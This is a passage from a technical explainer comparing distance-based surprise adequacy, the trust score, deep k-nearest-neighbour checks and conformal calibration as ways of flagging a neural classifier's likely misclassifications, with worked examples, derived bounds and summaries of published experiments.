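DSA1 and DSA2 both rank $x_4$ first and separate $x_1$ from $x_2$, as a boundary measure should. But they still rank $x_3$ second, although it is the farthest from the boundary. When an input is very far from both classes, its distances to them are almost equal, so both scores approach 1 whichever direction it lies in. Measuring from the test input corrects the mistake about direction, but the score is still not a distance to the boundary.

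### How much the variants helped

Ouyang and colleagues tested the scores on three image classifiers, counting the misclassified test images as the positive cases. For MNIST they trained a five-layer network that got 99.17% of 10,000 test images right. The industrial data were photographs of metal castings, which a network had to sort into sound and defective. It learned from 6,633 images and got 97.90% of 715 test images right. The ROC-AUC values for the last layer were:

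| Data | Misclassified images | DSA | DSA1 | DSA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 of 10,000 | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Castings | 15 of 715 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.991 |

DSA3 did best on both datasets, and deeper layers gave better results than earlier ones. DSA3 also did best on four sets of adversarial MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, it found misclassified images faster than the other scores did. The CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores tended to be dark.

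These figures depend on few errors, 15 on the castings and 83 on MNIST. Moving one misclassified casting from the bottom of the ordering to the top would raise ROC-AUC by 1/15, or about 0.067. DSA and DSA1 differ by 0.001 on the castings, the same change as when one misclassified image overtakes about ten correctly classified ones, so the difference means nothing. On MNIST, one image can change ROC-AUC by at most 1/83, or 0.012. The gain from DSA1 there is 0.007, which is too little to conclude much from one trained network.

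The gain from DSA3 is much larger on the castings. With the original score, the average misclassified casting had about 141 of the 700 correctly classified ones ranked above it. With DSA3, it had only about 6. At least three of the 15 misclassified castings must have changed rank to produce this gain, even if each moved as far as possible. The improvement is probably real for that network, but 15 errors are too few to show how large it would be elsewhere.

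DSA1 differs from the original only in the point from which it measures the second distance, so comparing the two tests the objection about direction. The objection is right about the geometry, but measuring from the other point hardly helped to find errors. One likely reason is that accurate networks place most test inputs so close to their reference points that it makes little difference which of the two the second distance starts from. Almost all of the improvement came from replacing single neighbours with averages.

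The choice of layer may explain why averaging helped so much on the castings. The last layer there was the output layer, which has only one or two neurons in a two-class network. If their activations are probabilities, every trace lies on a line. With thousands of training images on one line, even an uncertain test image is likely to have a training image of its predicted class very close to it, which makes $dist_a$ nearly zero. The 20 nearest images would be more spread out in the sparse middle of the line than at its crowded ends, so averaging over them would give uncertain images higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also compared the scores with one another and with random selection, but not with softmax confidence, which is an obvious alternative for a two-class output layer.

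Other results on class centres are mixed. Vekariya and colleagues measured the average distance of a test set's traces from the centres of their true classes. This distance had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the test set exposed 129 deliberately faulty versions of three kinds of image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the coverage measure based on DSA. But the method scores whole test sets and needs the true labels, so the result does not show that distance to a centre picks out individual mistakes. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a simple class-centre distance to softmax confidence did not improve error detection. One suggested reason is that the two measures overlap, with a rank correlation of about 0.39, and that what distance adds may be mostly noise. The paper leaves open whether a nearest-neighbour distance would do better.

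### When the tester wants unfamiliar inputs

A defender of DSA can reply that finding inputs near a boundary was never its main purpose. In the summary of their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues define the value of a test input by how far out of distribution it is, although the article repeats the passage about boundaries. For a tester looking for unfamiliar inputs, $x_3$ deserves its high score because it is unlike anything in the training set. A tester who relied on either boundary distance or softmax confidence would treat it as safe. The airplane that a classifier of cats and dogs labels with great confidence is the same kind of input. On this view, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should also get equal scores, since they are equally far from the nearest familiar example.

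The reply is reasonable, but it makes the division by $dist_b$ harder to justify. Suppose two inputs are each 2 units from their reference points, and the nearest other class is 4 units from one reference point and 10 units from the other. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, although by distance they are equally unfamiliar. Dividing by the usual spacing between examples within the class would be a better way to measure unfamiliarity alone. Dividing by $dist_b$ makes more sense if the score is meant as a rough measure of risk, which is different from both unfamiliarity and distance to a boundary. An input 2 units from its reference point is more likely to be in the wrong class if the nearest other class is 4 units from that point than if that class is 10 units away.

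Kim and colleagues (2023) compared DSA's rankings with those from LSA and from the score based on the Mahalanobis distance. For classifiers, they computed both of these scores within the predicted class, so neither uses any distance to another class. On MNIST, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, the rank correlations with DSA were between 0.71 and 0.86, which suggests that DSA on these datasets largely measures unfamiliarity rather than nearness to a class boundary. On CIFAR-10, the correlations with DSA were only 0.10 and 0.23, although the correlation between the other two scores was 0.85.

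Kim and colleagues conclude that DSA captures a different aspect of surprise on CIFAR-10, but they do not identify it. It could be closeness to other classes or the noise from relying on single neighbours. Ranking the same test images by distance to the boundary in the last hidden layer, and correlating that ranking with DSA, would help to distinguish these explanations, but their comparison covers only the three surprise scores.

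## How does the score differ from the trust score?

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces the trust score, which compares nearly the same two distances as DSA but measures both from the test input. (This is Been Kim, who had no part in the DSA papers.) The trust score helps someone decide whether to accept a particular prediction, and a high value favours accepting it. A doctor might see the score next to a suggested diagnosis, or a company might send low-scoring cases to a human operator.

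### How the trust score works

The calculation has two stages. The first thins out each class separately. For each training example, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains $k$ examples of the same class, counting the example itself. A large radius means that the example has few close neighbours and may be an outlier. Then drop the examples with the largest radii, up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the class. If $X$ is the set of examples of one class and $r_k(x)$ is the radius for example $x$, the remaining examples are

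$$\hat H_\alpha = \{x \in X : r_k(x) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the radii exceed. In a class of 1,000 examples with $\alpha = 1/8$, the filter removes at most 125. Jiang and colleagues kept $k$ at 10 and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out parts of the training set and keeping the best.

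In the second stage, the classifier $h$ predicts a class $h(x)$ for the test input $x$. Let $\tilde h(x)$ be the nearest of the other classes, and let $d(x, \hat H)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest remaining example of a class. The trust score is

$$\xi(h, x) = \frac{d(x, \hat H_{\tilde h(x)})}{d(x, \hat H_{h(x)})}.$$

A trust score below 1 means that some other class is nearer to the input than the predicted class. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest remaining example would then predict a different class from the network.

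In the earlier two-dimensional example, $x_1$ at (1, 0) is 3 units from the nearest class B trace and 1 unit from the nearest class A trace, so its trust score without filtering is 3. The trust scores of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 5, 1.1 and 0.6.

With $\alpha = 0$ the filter removes nothing. If the two scores also use the same layer and the same labels, the trust score is the reciprocal of Ouyang and colleagues' DSA1.

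The trust score does not require activations. Jiang and colleagues point out that its distances can come from any representation of the data, including the raw inputs. It therefore works for classifiers without layers, such as a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

### What changes besides the formula

| | DSA | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the other-class distance | Reference point | Test input |
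| Training examples used | All | Those left after the density filter |
| What defines a class | The network's predictions | The true labels |
| Sign of trouble | High value | Low value |

The two scores run in opposite directions, but a tester can fix that by taking the reciprocal of either one. The choice of labels matters more. The fifth training example from earlier, at (2, 0), has true label B, but the network predicts A. DSA counts it as class A, so adding it lowers the DSA of $x_4$ from 0.625 to 0.25 and makes $x_4$ look safer. The trust score counts it as a class B example only 0.5 units from $x_4$, so the trust score of $x_4$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and $x_4$ looks more dangerous.

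The trust score is the better guide if the network is wrong about that example, and DSA is if the human label is wrong.

The density filter can reverse this effect. With $k = 2$, the radius is 2 for the example at (2, 0) and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for each of the other two class B examples. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the filter can drop one of the three, so it drops the one at (2, 0), and the trust score of $x_4$ goes back to 0.6. Class A loses nothing, because a third of two examples is less than one. The filter depends only on how crowded an example's surroundings are, so it removes mislabelled outliers and correctly labelled but unusual examples alike. The code that Jiang and colleagues released also has a filter that drops examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, but they did not experiment with it.

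If the network predicts a class that it never predicted for any training example, DSA is undefined. The trust score uses true labels, so it still has a value as long as the training set contains examples with that label.

### How far apart the two scores can be

When both scores use the same traces and classes, with no filter, the value of either score puts bounds on the other. Neither paper gives the bounds below, but they follow from the triangle inequality alone, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

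If $a$ is $dist_a$, $b$ is $dist_b$ and $c$ is the distance from the test input to the nearest trace of another class, then DSA is $r = a/b$, DSA1 is $s = a/c$ and the trust score is $c/a$.

Start at the test input, go to the reference point, and continue to the nearest other-class trace from there. This route has length $a + b$ and ends in another class, so the nearest other-class trace to the test input cannot be farther away than that, and $c \le a + b$. Now start at the reference point, go to the test input, and continue to the other-class trace nearest to the input. This route has length $a + c$, so $b \le a + c$, which means that $c \ge b - a$. Dividing $a$ by these limits on $c$ gives

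$$s \ge \frac{r}{1 + r}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \le \frac{r}{1 - r} \ \text{ when } r < 1.$$

The result is simpler in terms of the trust score. Dividing the limits on $c$ by $a$ gives

$$\frac{1}{r} - 1 \;\le\; \text{trust score} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} + 1,$$

so the unfiltered trust score is always within 1 of the reciprocal of DSA. The four example inputs agree with the bounds:

| Input | DSA ($r$) | Lower bound $r/(1+r)$ | DSA1 ($s$) | Upper bound $r/(1-r)$ | Trust score |
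|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 5 |
| $x_3$ | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | none | 1.1 |
| $x_4$ | 0.625 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.6 |

All four inputs lie on the line through the reference point at (0, 0) and the class B trace at (4, 0), so each falls exactly on one of its bounds. Real traces would usually fall between the bounds.

If DSA is below 1/2, the upper bound on $s$ is below 1, so $a$ is smaller than $c$ and the nearest training trace belongs to the predicted class. This applies to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The threshold cannot be higher, since an input at (2.1, 0) with predicted class A would have a DSA of 0.525 but be 2.1 units from class A and only 1.9 from class B. However, a DSA above 1/2 doesn't show that the nearest trace belongs to another class. The DSA of $x_3$ is 10, but its nearest training trace still belongs to class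 A.

The bounds also show where the two rankings can disagree. If the reciprocals of two inputs' DSA scores differ by more than 2, the inputs must be in the same order in both rankings. For example, DSA scores of 0.05 and 0.1 have reciprocals of 20 and 10, so the first input must have the higher trust score. But inputs with a DSA above 1/2 all have reciprocals between 0 and 2, so the bounds allow any two of them to swap places. These inputs are at the top of the DSA ranking, where a tester with a limited budget would start labelling.

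In the example, the most suspicious input is $x_3$ according to DSA and $x_4$ according to the trust score. Someone looking for likely mistakes would probably want to see $x_4$ first, and someone looking for gaps in the training data would want $x_3$.

The trust score does not mark $x_3$ as safe, though, because a very high DSA limits the trust score to a little over 1. A tester who checked every input with a trust score below 2 would catch both $x_3$ and $x_4$. But the trust score cannot separate a very strange input from an ordinary one halfway between two classes, because both score about 1.

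### What the theorem guarantees

DSA was motivated by an intuition about class boundaries, while the trust score is supported by a theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier. This classifier always picks the most probable label for an input, based on the true label probabilities, so no other classifier can make fewer mistakes on average. Theorem 4 in the trust score paper gives conditions under which a high trust score means that the network agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier and a low score means that it disagrees.

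The assumptions are fairly strong:

- Most examples of each class lie on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The rest are scattered noise, and the filter must remove a larger fraction of the class than the noise makes up.
- The dense region of each class has no arbitrarily thin parts, and the density changes neither too suddenly nor too gradually at its edge.
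- Relative distance indicates which class is more likely. For some margin $\gamma$, whenever the distance from an input to the dense region of class $i$ is less than $1 - \gamma$ times its distance to that of class $j$, the input is more likely to belong to $i$ than to $j$.
- Every class has some chance of occurring, $k$ is in a suitable range, and the training set is large enough.

If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the training set is so large that sampling error is negligible, a trust score below 0.8 means that the network's prediction differs from that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score above 1.25 (the reciprocal of 0.8) means that the two agree. The theorem does not determine whether they agree when the score is between 0.8 and 1.25. If these conditions held in the two-dimensional example, the network would disagree with the Bayes-optimal classifier on $x_4$ and agree with it on $x_1$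 and $x_2$, while $x_3$, at 1.1, would be undecided.

The thresholds are stricter for real training sets, to allow for error in estimating the dense regions. The theorem holds with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once, so it applies regardless of how the classifier was trained.

A classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of scrawls of a certain shape are 4s and 40% are 9s, the Bayes-optimal classifier labels them all as 4s and is wrong 40% of the time, as is any network that agrees with it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the trust score can predict when a classifier is making "an unreasonable decision", which is different from predicting misclassification.

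The theorem assumes that the relatively nearer class is the more likely one, so it mainly has to show that the filtered training examples give accurate enough distances. This is a substantial result, because the paper proves that the estimation error depends on the number of dimensions of the surface on which the data lie, rather than of the space around it. But it doesn't show that relative distance is a good guide to the more likely class in a particular layer of a particular network.

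Even this dependence on dimension can be severe. One term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the surface's dimension. Halving that term requires $2^{2d}$ times as much data, or 16 times for a two-dimensional surface and about a trillion times for a 20-dimensional one.

The theorem also does not cover every use of the score. It requires the filter to remove more than the noise, so $\alpha$ has to be greater than zero, but Jiang and colleagues skipped the filter in their image experiments to save time. It also treats the training examples as a random sample in a fixed space, whereas in a hidden layer those same examples helped shape the space.

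### Why the proof does not carry over to DSA

The proof first shows that the test input's distance to the remaining examples of a class is close to its distance to the true dense region of that class. It then applies the assumption about relative distance to the ratio of two such distances. Both distances must start at the test input, because the question is which label is more likely there. DSA's $dist_b$ starts at the reference point, so the assumption does not apply to DSA's ratio.

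The bounds derived above rescue half of the theorem for a modified version of DSA. Suppose a tester computed DSA with true labels and with the filtered examples. A low DSA would then guarantee a high trust score, and so agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. Setting the upper bound $r/(1-r)$ below $1 - \gamma$ gives the condition

$$\text{DSA} < \frac{1 - \gamma}{2 - \gamma},$$

again ignoring sampling error. For $\gamma = 0.2$ the limit is about 0.44.

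The other half of the guarantee fails, because no DSA, however high, can prove that the network disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier. That proof needs a trust score below $1 - \gamma$, but a high DSA can only establish that the trust score is at most $1 + 1/r$, which is always more than 1. The example of $x_3$ shows why. A high value of this modified DSA only means that the reassurance a low value can give is missing. DSA as Kim and colleagues defined it, with predicted classes and no filter, doesn't have even the first half of the guarantee.

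### How well the trust score finds mistakes

Jiang and colleagues compared how well the trust score and the classifier's own confidence identify trustworthy and suspicious predictions. For trustworthy predictions, they took the test inputs above a given percentile of each score and counted how many the classifier had got right. For suspicious predictions, they took the lowest-scoring inputs and counted how many it had got wrong.

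The first experiments tested the trust score on five tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data. Each dataset was used to train a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression, which is a simple classifier with flat boundaries. In each run, a random half of the data was used to compute the trust score and the other half to test it. The trust score was consistently more precise than the classifier's confidence on both tasks.

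The trust score also did better than the ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes, which ignores the prediction. With only two classes, that ratio is the same whether the predicted class is the nearer or the farther, so the trust score's advantage is not surprising.

In another experiment, a neural network trained for longer and longer on a small set of digits. As the network became more accurate, the trust score remained better than confidence, but by less and less. This makes sense if nearby examples help mainly when they contain information the classifier has not yet learned to use.

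The results on images were much weaker. The networks classified 99.07% of test images correctly on MNIST, 95.45% on a set of house-number photographs, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues computed the trust score from the raw outputs before softmax, from the layer before those, and from that layer compressed to 20 numbers, but the choice made little difference. On the first three datasets, the trust score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Filtering with a value of $\alpha$ chosen by cross-validation did not help either.

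High accuracy might explain the small gains on MNIST but not the failure on CIFAR-100, where the network was wrong on almost 30% of the test images. One possible reason for the failure, which the experiments did not test, is that CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and only 500 training images of each. An image might be near any of the 99 other classes, so its distance to the predicted class may often be similar to its distance to the nearest other class.

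### Later evaluations

An independent comparison found a different pattern. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, tested several ways of telling correct predictions from wrong ones, and averaged each result over five runs. These are the ROC-AUC values for softmax confidence (or its equivalent in other classifiers) and the trust score:

| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score |
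|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Landsat (satellite data) | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Credit-card default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 |
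| MNIST | Neural network | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.87 |

On the tabular data, the trust score did better than confidence in only three of the nine comparisons. Its largest gain was with logistic regression on letter recognition. Logistic regression's flat boundaries probably separate the letters badly, so nearby examples would provide a lot of extra information. With a random forest on the same data, confidence did better. On the credit-card data, the trust score did worse with all three classifiers.

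These results cast doubt on a general rule that the trust score is better for tabular data. Xiong and colleagues describe the trust score without its density filter, and if they also ran it that way, the missing filter may explain part of the difference. Still, the varied outcomes of the nine comparisons suggest that the dataset and the classifier matter more than whether the data are tabular.

The trust score did better on images than Jiang and colleagues had found. On MNIST, its gain over confidence was particularly large in average precision, which rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Average precision is higher when a ranking puts misclassified inputs ahead of correctly classified ones. Weaker networks could explain the better results, since some of the image classifiers were shallow and the trust score's advantage tends to be larger when accuracy is lower.

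Xiong and colleagues then trained a small model to combine the two kinds of evidence, using the classifier's output and the test input's similarity to several neighbours in every class. This model beat both confidence and the trust score in all nine tabular comparisons. With a neural network as the classifier, the gain was small on credit-card default, where the model reached 0.70, compared with 0.69 for confidence and 0.60 for the trust score. The gain was larger on letter recognition, where it reached 0.95, compared with 0.91 for confidence and 0.89 for the trust score.

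Distances to neighbours can add useful information to confidence even where they are the weaker score on their own. *ShiftGuard* found no benefit from adding a distance to softmax confidence, but it used distance to a class centre, which it explicitly distinguishes from the trust score. Unlike a class centre, nearest neighbours can represent a class that forms several separate clusters.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), a replicability study, reports that in 2019 Corbière and colleagues found the trust score ineffective on large datasets and complex models. They proposed an alternative, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. But in tests by Xiong and colleagues, the trust score did at least as well as ConfidNet on all three image datasets, with ROC-AUC values of 0.96 against 0.92 on MNIST and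 nearly equal values on the other two. Each of those datasets has only ten classes, so the tests do not show how well the trust score works with a hundred or a thousand.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) applies the trust score to much larger problems, including ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each input, chosen so that a fixed share of the sets, here 90%, contain the true label. That share is an average, so the sets may contain the true label almost every time for easy inputs and far less often when the network is confident and wrong. Kaur and colleagues therefore adjusted the sets using both softmax confidence and the trust score.

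Kaur and colleagues grouped the test images by confidence and by how highly the network had ranked the true label, and measured how far the coverage in each group was from 90%. On ImageNet, the average gap fell from 33.1 percentage points with the standard method to 23.7 with theirs. On Places365, a collection of place photographs, it fell from 25.6 to 22.1. Overall coverage stayed at 90%, but the average ImageNet set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4, which makes it much less informative. The standard method adjusts for neither confidence nor the trust score, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the trust score. Kaur and colleagues also warn that their method may not help where the trust score poorly predicts the rank of the true label.

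*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) includes the trust score among 20 ways of detecting a classifier's failures on corrupted images. The trust score's average ROC-AUC was 0.789 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with a WideResNet-28-10 network. It did worst on images with added noise, at 0.687, and best on simulated weather, at 0.839. ASH, a method that modifies the activations before computing a score, averaged 0.762 on the same network. The trust score is thus clearly better than guessing with 100 classes. This is compatible with the earlier negative result, which came from a comparison with softmax confidence.

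### Comparing the two scores directly

No published experiment seems to compare DSA with the trust score under those names. Software testers study DSA, while the trust score appears mostly in research on when to accept a prediction. Li and colleagues tested 23 baselines for ordering test inputs, including six surprise scores, one of which was a version of DSA computed class by class. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares 15 ways of selecting tests, with LSA and DSA as its surprise scores. The trust score is not among the surprise scores in either study. Xiong and colleagues did not include DSA.

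The closest substitute for a direct comparison is Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of DSA with DSA1, in which the two scores identified misclassified images almost equally well. If both use predicted classes, ranking inputs from highest to lowest DSA1 is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest unfiltered trust score. The bounds make the similar results less surprising, since few pairs of images can change order if most have a very low DSA. A tester who labels only the top of the list might see a larger difference. The comparison also leaves out the density filter and the true labels, and the bounds don't limit how much those can change the ranking.

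## How does the score relate to deep k-nearest-neighbour methods?

An input's DSA depends on a single reference point and often on a single layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a check that uses many training examples in every layer. Their method, deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), counts the input's neighbours whose labels differ from a proposed class and compares that count with the counts for ordinary inputs.

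Papernot and McDaniel start from the fact that each layer of a network produces its own representation of the input. If the network labels a panda as a school bus, the raw image still belongs with the pandas, but the final output belongs with the school buses. Some layer in between must have moved the image from one group to the other, and the labels of its nearest neighbours at each layer should show where this happened.

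### How DkNN works

After training the network in the usual way, the tester records the trace of every training example in every layer, along with the example's true label. The tester also needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that played no part in training. Checking a new input $x$ takes five steps:

1. Run $x$ through the network and record its trace in each of the $l$ layers.
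2. In each layer $\lambda$, find the $k$ training examples with the most similar traces and list their labels. Call this list $\Omega_\lambda$.
3. For each class $j$, count the labels in all the lists that are not $j$. This count is the nonconformity $\alpha(x, j)$.
4. For each class, calculate the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity with their true label is at least as large as $\alpha(x, j)$. This share is the p-value $p_j(x)$.
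5. Predict the class with the largest p-value.

If $A$ is the list of nonconformities in the calibration set, then

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\big|, \qquad p_j(x) = \frac{|\{a \in A : a \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

DkNN gives two numbers with each prediction, credibility and confidence. Credibility is the largest p-value, which is low when even the best label fits the input worse than true labels usually fit their inputs. Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, which is high when every other label fits badly.

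Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search that compares each input with only a short list of likely neighbours, because the early layers of their networks have tens of thousands of neurons. They measured similarity by the angle between two traces, which does not depend on their lengths.

For a small example, take two layers, $k = 5$ and three classes, the digits 4, 7 and 9. Each input then has ten neighbours in total, and a nonconformity between 0 and 10. Suppose the calibration set has 20 images with these nonconformities:

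| Disagreeing labels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A clear image has neighbours labelled 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 in the first layer and 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 in the second. Three of the ten labels differ from 4, seven differ from 9 and all ten differ from 7. Five of the 20 calibration images have a nonconformity of 3 or more, so the p-value for 4 is 0.25. The p-values for 9 and 7 are 0.05 and 0. DkNN predicts 4, with a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.25.

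A strange image has neighbours labelled 4, 7, 7, 9, 9 and then 4, 4, 7, 9, 9. Six labels disagree with 9, seven disagree with 4, and seven disagree with 7. The p-values are 0.10 for 9 and 0.05 for both 4 and 7, so DkNN predicts 9 with a credibility of 0.10. Its confidence is again 0.95, because the other labels fit as badly as before. Papernot and McDaniel also found high confidence on most inputs, and focused on credibility.

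### What the experiments found

The experiments used MNIST, the house-number photographs and a set of traffic signs, with $k = 75$ and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. DkNN's predictions were about as accurate as the network's, with 99.1% correct compared with 99.2% on MNIST, and 90.9% compared with 90.6% on house numbers.

Papernot and McDaniel then showed the networks images from outside their training data. These were the average scores:

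| Network trained on | Shown | DkNN credibility | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The lower averages show that unfamiliar inputs get low credibility, but not that credibility separates them from ordinary inputs better than softmax confidence does. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, so it could not have averaged 6%. It was also above 80% on almost all ordinary test images, so an average of 33% on unfamiliar inputs is a steep drop. Credibility, by contrast, varied widely on ordinary house-number images. Comparing ROC-AUC values would have tested which measure separates the two kinds of input better.

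Credibility also helped Papernot and McDaniel find mislabelled test images. They searched for images that DkNN labelled with high credibility but differently from the dataset, and found a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1, among others.

The nearest neighbours can help explain a prediction. An ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class, measured in the last hidden layer, all showed basketball players, seven black and three white, and the ball was often in the air, as in the test image. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were all white tennis players on green backgrounds. They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the original label, alongside any effect of skin colour.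 A tester can inspect a DSA reference point in the same way, although one image provides much less evidence than ten.

DkNN's accuracy on adversarial examples varied greatly with the attack. When the attack searched for very small changes, the MNIST network alone got 0.7% of the images right and DkNN got 94.4%. When the attack took many small steps towards an error, DkNN got only 16.8% right. Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on DkNN, which alters an image until its first-layer trace matches that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of house numbers, but they judged the successful images they displayed to be ambiguous or visibly changed into the other digit. Other researchers later disputed how well DkNN resists attack.

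### Counting labels and measuring distances

| | DSA | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Ratio of two distances | Number of disagreeing labels |
| Neighbours | One of the predicted class, and that one's nearest neighbour in another class | $k$ in each layer, from any class |
| Layers | One chosen layer or set of layers | All |
| Classes of the training examples | The network's predictions | True labels |
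| Result | A ratio with no upper limit | A prediction with two values between 0 and 1 |

The simplest DkNN has one layer and $k = 1$. If it also uses Euclidean distance and predicted classes, its nonconformity for the predicted class is 0 when the nearest training trace belongs to that class and 1 otherwise. If the DSA is below 1/2, this nonconformity must be 0, by the same argument that relates DSA to the trust score. In the two-dimensional example, the nonconformity is 0 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and 1 for $x_4$.

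DkNN's count thus doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. The input $x_3$ is 40 units from its nearest neighbour and has a DSA of 10, but that neighbour has the right label, so the simplest DkNN treats it as ordinary. With more layers and neighbours, DkNN detects unfamiliar inputs if their neighbours have a mixture of labels, as evidently happened often with the letters and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The airplane that shares the features of a cat might still go undetected, since all its neighbours might be cats.

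DkNN is also less sensitive than DSA to stray training examples, since each one can change the count by at most 1 in each layer.

Using every layer helps when an input is close to examples of one class in early layers and another class in later ones. On the traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours of adversarial examples had more varied labels in the early layers than the neighbours of unaltered images did. DSA does not capture this evidence if it is computed only in a late layer, where the altered image may already be among examples of the wrong class. But the neighbours of ordinary images also have mixed labels in early layers, and DkNN gives each layer equal weight. Calibration allows for this because the calibration images have the same mixture, but the noise from early layers can still hide a small disagreement in the late layers.

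### Turning DSA into a calibrated score

A DSA of 0.6 might be typical for one network and very rare for another. Calibration replaces it with the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high. Conformal prediction uses this kind of calibration, and Shafer and Vovk explain in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) that any real-valued function can serve as the nonconformity measure, which scores how unusual an example is. The resulting sets of labels are valid whichever function the user picks, but they are small only if the function measures unusualness well.

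The easiest version leaves the network's prediction alone. The tester computes DSA for $n$ held-out inputs $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and then, for a new input $x$, calculates

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{DSA}(c_i) \ge \text{DSA}(x)\}|}{n + 1}.$$

If 19 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as $x$, the p-value is 20/1000, or 0.02. When $x$ comes from the same source as the held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all $n + 1$ scores. A tester who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average.

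The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts $x$ itself, as in Shafer and Vovk's rule. DkNN's formula omits this 1, which is why a p-value in the digit example could be 0. With 750 calibration examples, the two formulas' p-values differ by at most 1/751.

This calibration doesn't need labels, because DSA uses only the network's predictions. It also doesn't make the score better at finding mistakes. A higher DSA never gives a higher p-value, so the order of the inputs, ROC-AUC and APFD all stay the same except for the effect of new ties. Comparing each input only with held-out inputs of the same predicted class could change the order, and would help if a DSA of 0.6 were common among inputs predicted to be 8s but rare among those predicted to be 1s.

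The held-out inputs cannot come from the training set, because a training example is its own nearest neighbour and so has a DSA of 0. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a Python library for conformal prediction, notes the same problem for nearest-neighbour measures in general and removes each example from the set before scoring it. Doing this for DSA would remove the zeros, but the network's weights have still been fitted to the training examples. Their traces probably lie closer to their own class than the traces of new inputs do, which would make ordinary new inputs look too surprising.

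A fuller version scores every possible label, as DkNN does. For a proposed class $j$, let $x_j$ be the training example of class $j$ nearest to $x$, and define

$$\text{DSA}_j(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_j) \rVert}{\min_{t \in T,\; D(t) \neq j} \lVert \alpha(x_j) - \alpha(t) \rVert}.$$

The calibration examples now need true labels, and each one's score is its DSA for that label. The tester keeps every label whose p-value is above some $\varepsilon$. The kept labels include the true label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, averaged over inputs.

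Suppose there are 19 calibration scores for the two-dimensional example. Nine are at least 0.25, five are at least 0.375, two are at least 0.625, one is at least 0.75 and none reaches 1.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the results are:

| Input | DSA for A | p-value for A | DSA for B | p-value for B | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | A |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.05 | A |
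| $x_3$ | 10 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.05 | None |
| $x_4$ | 0.625 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.30 | A and B |

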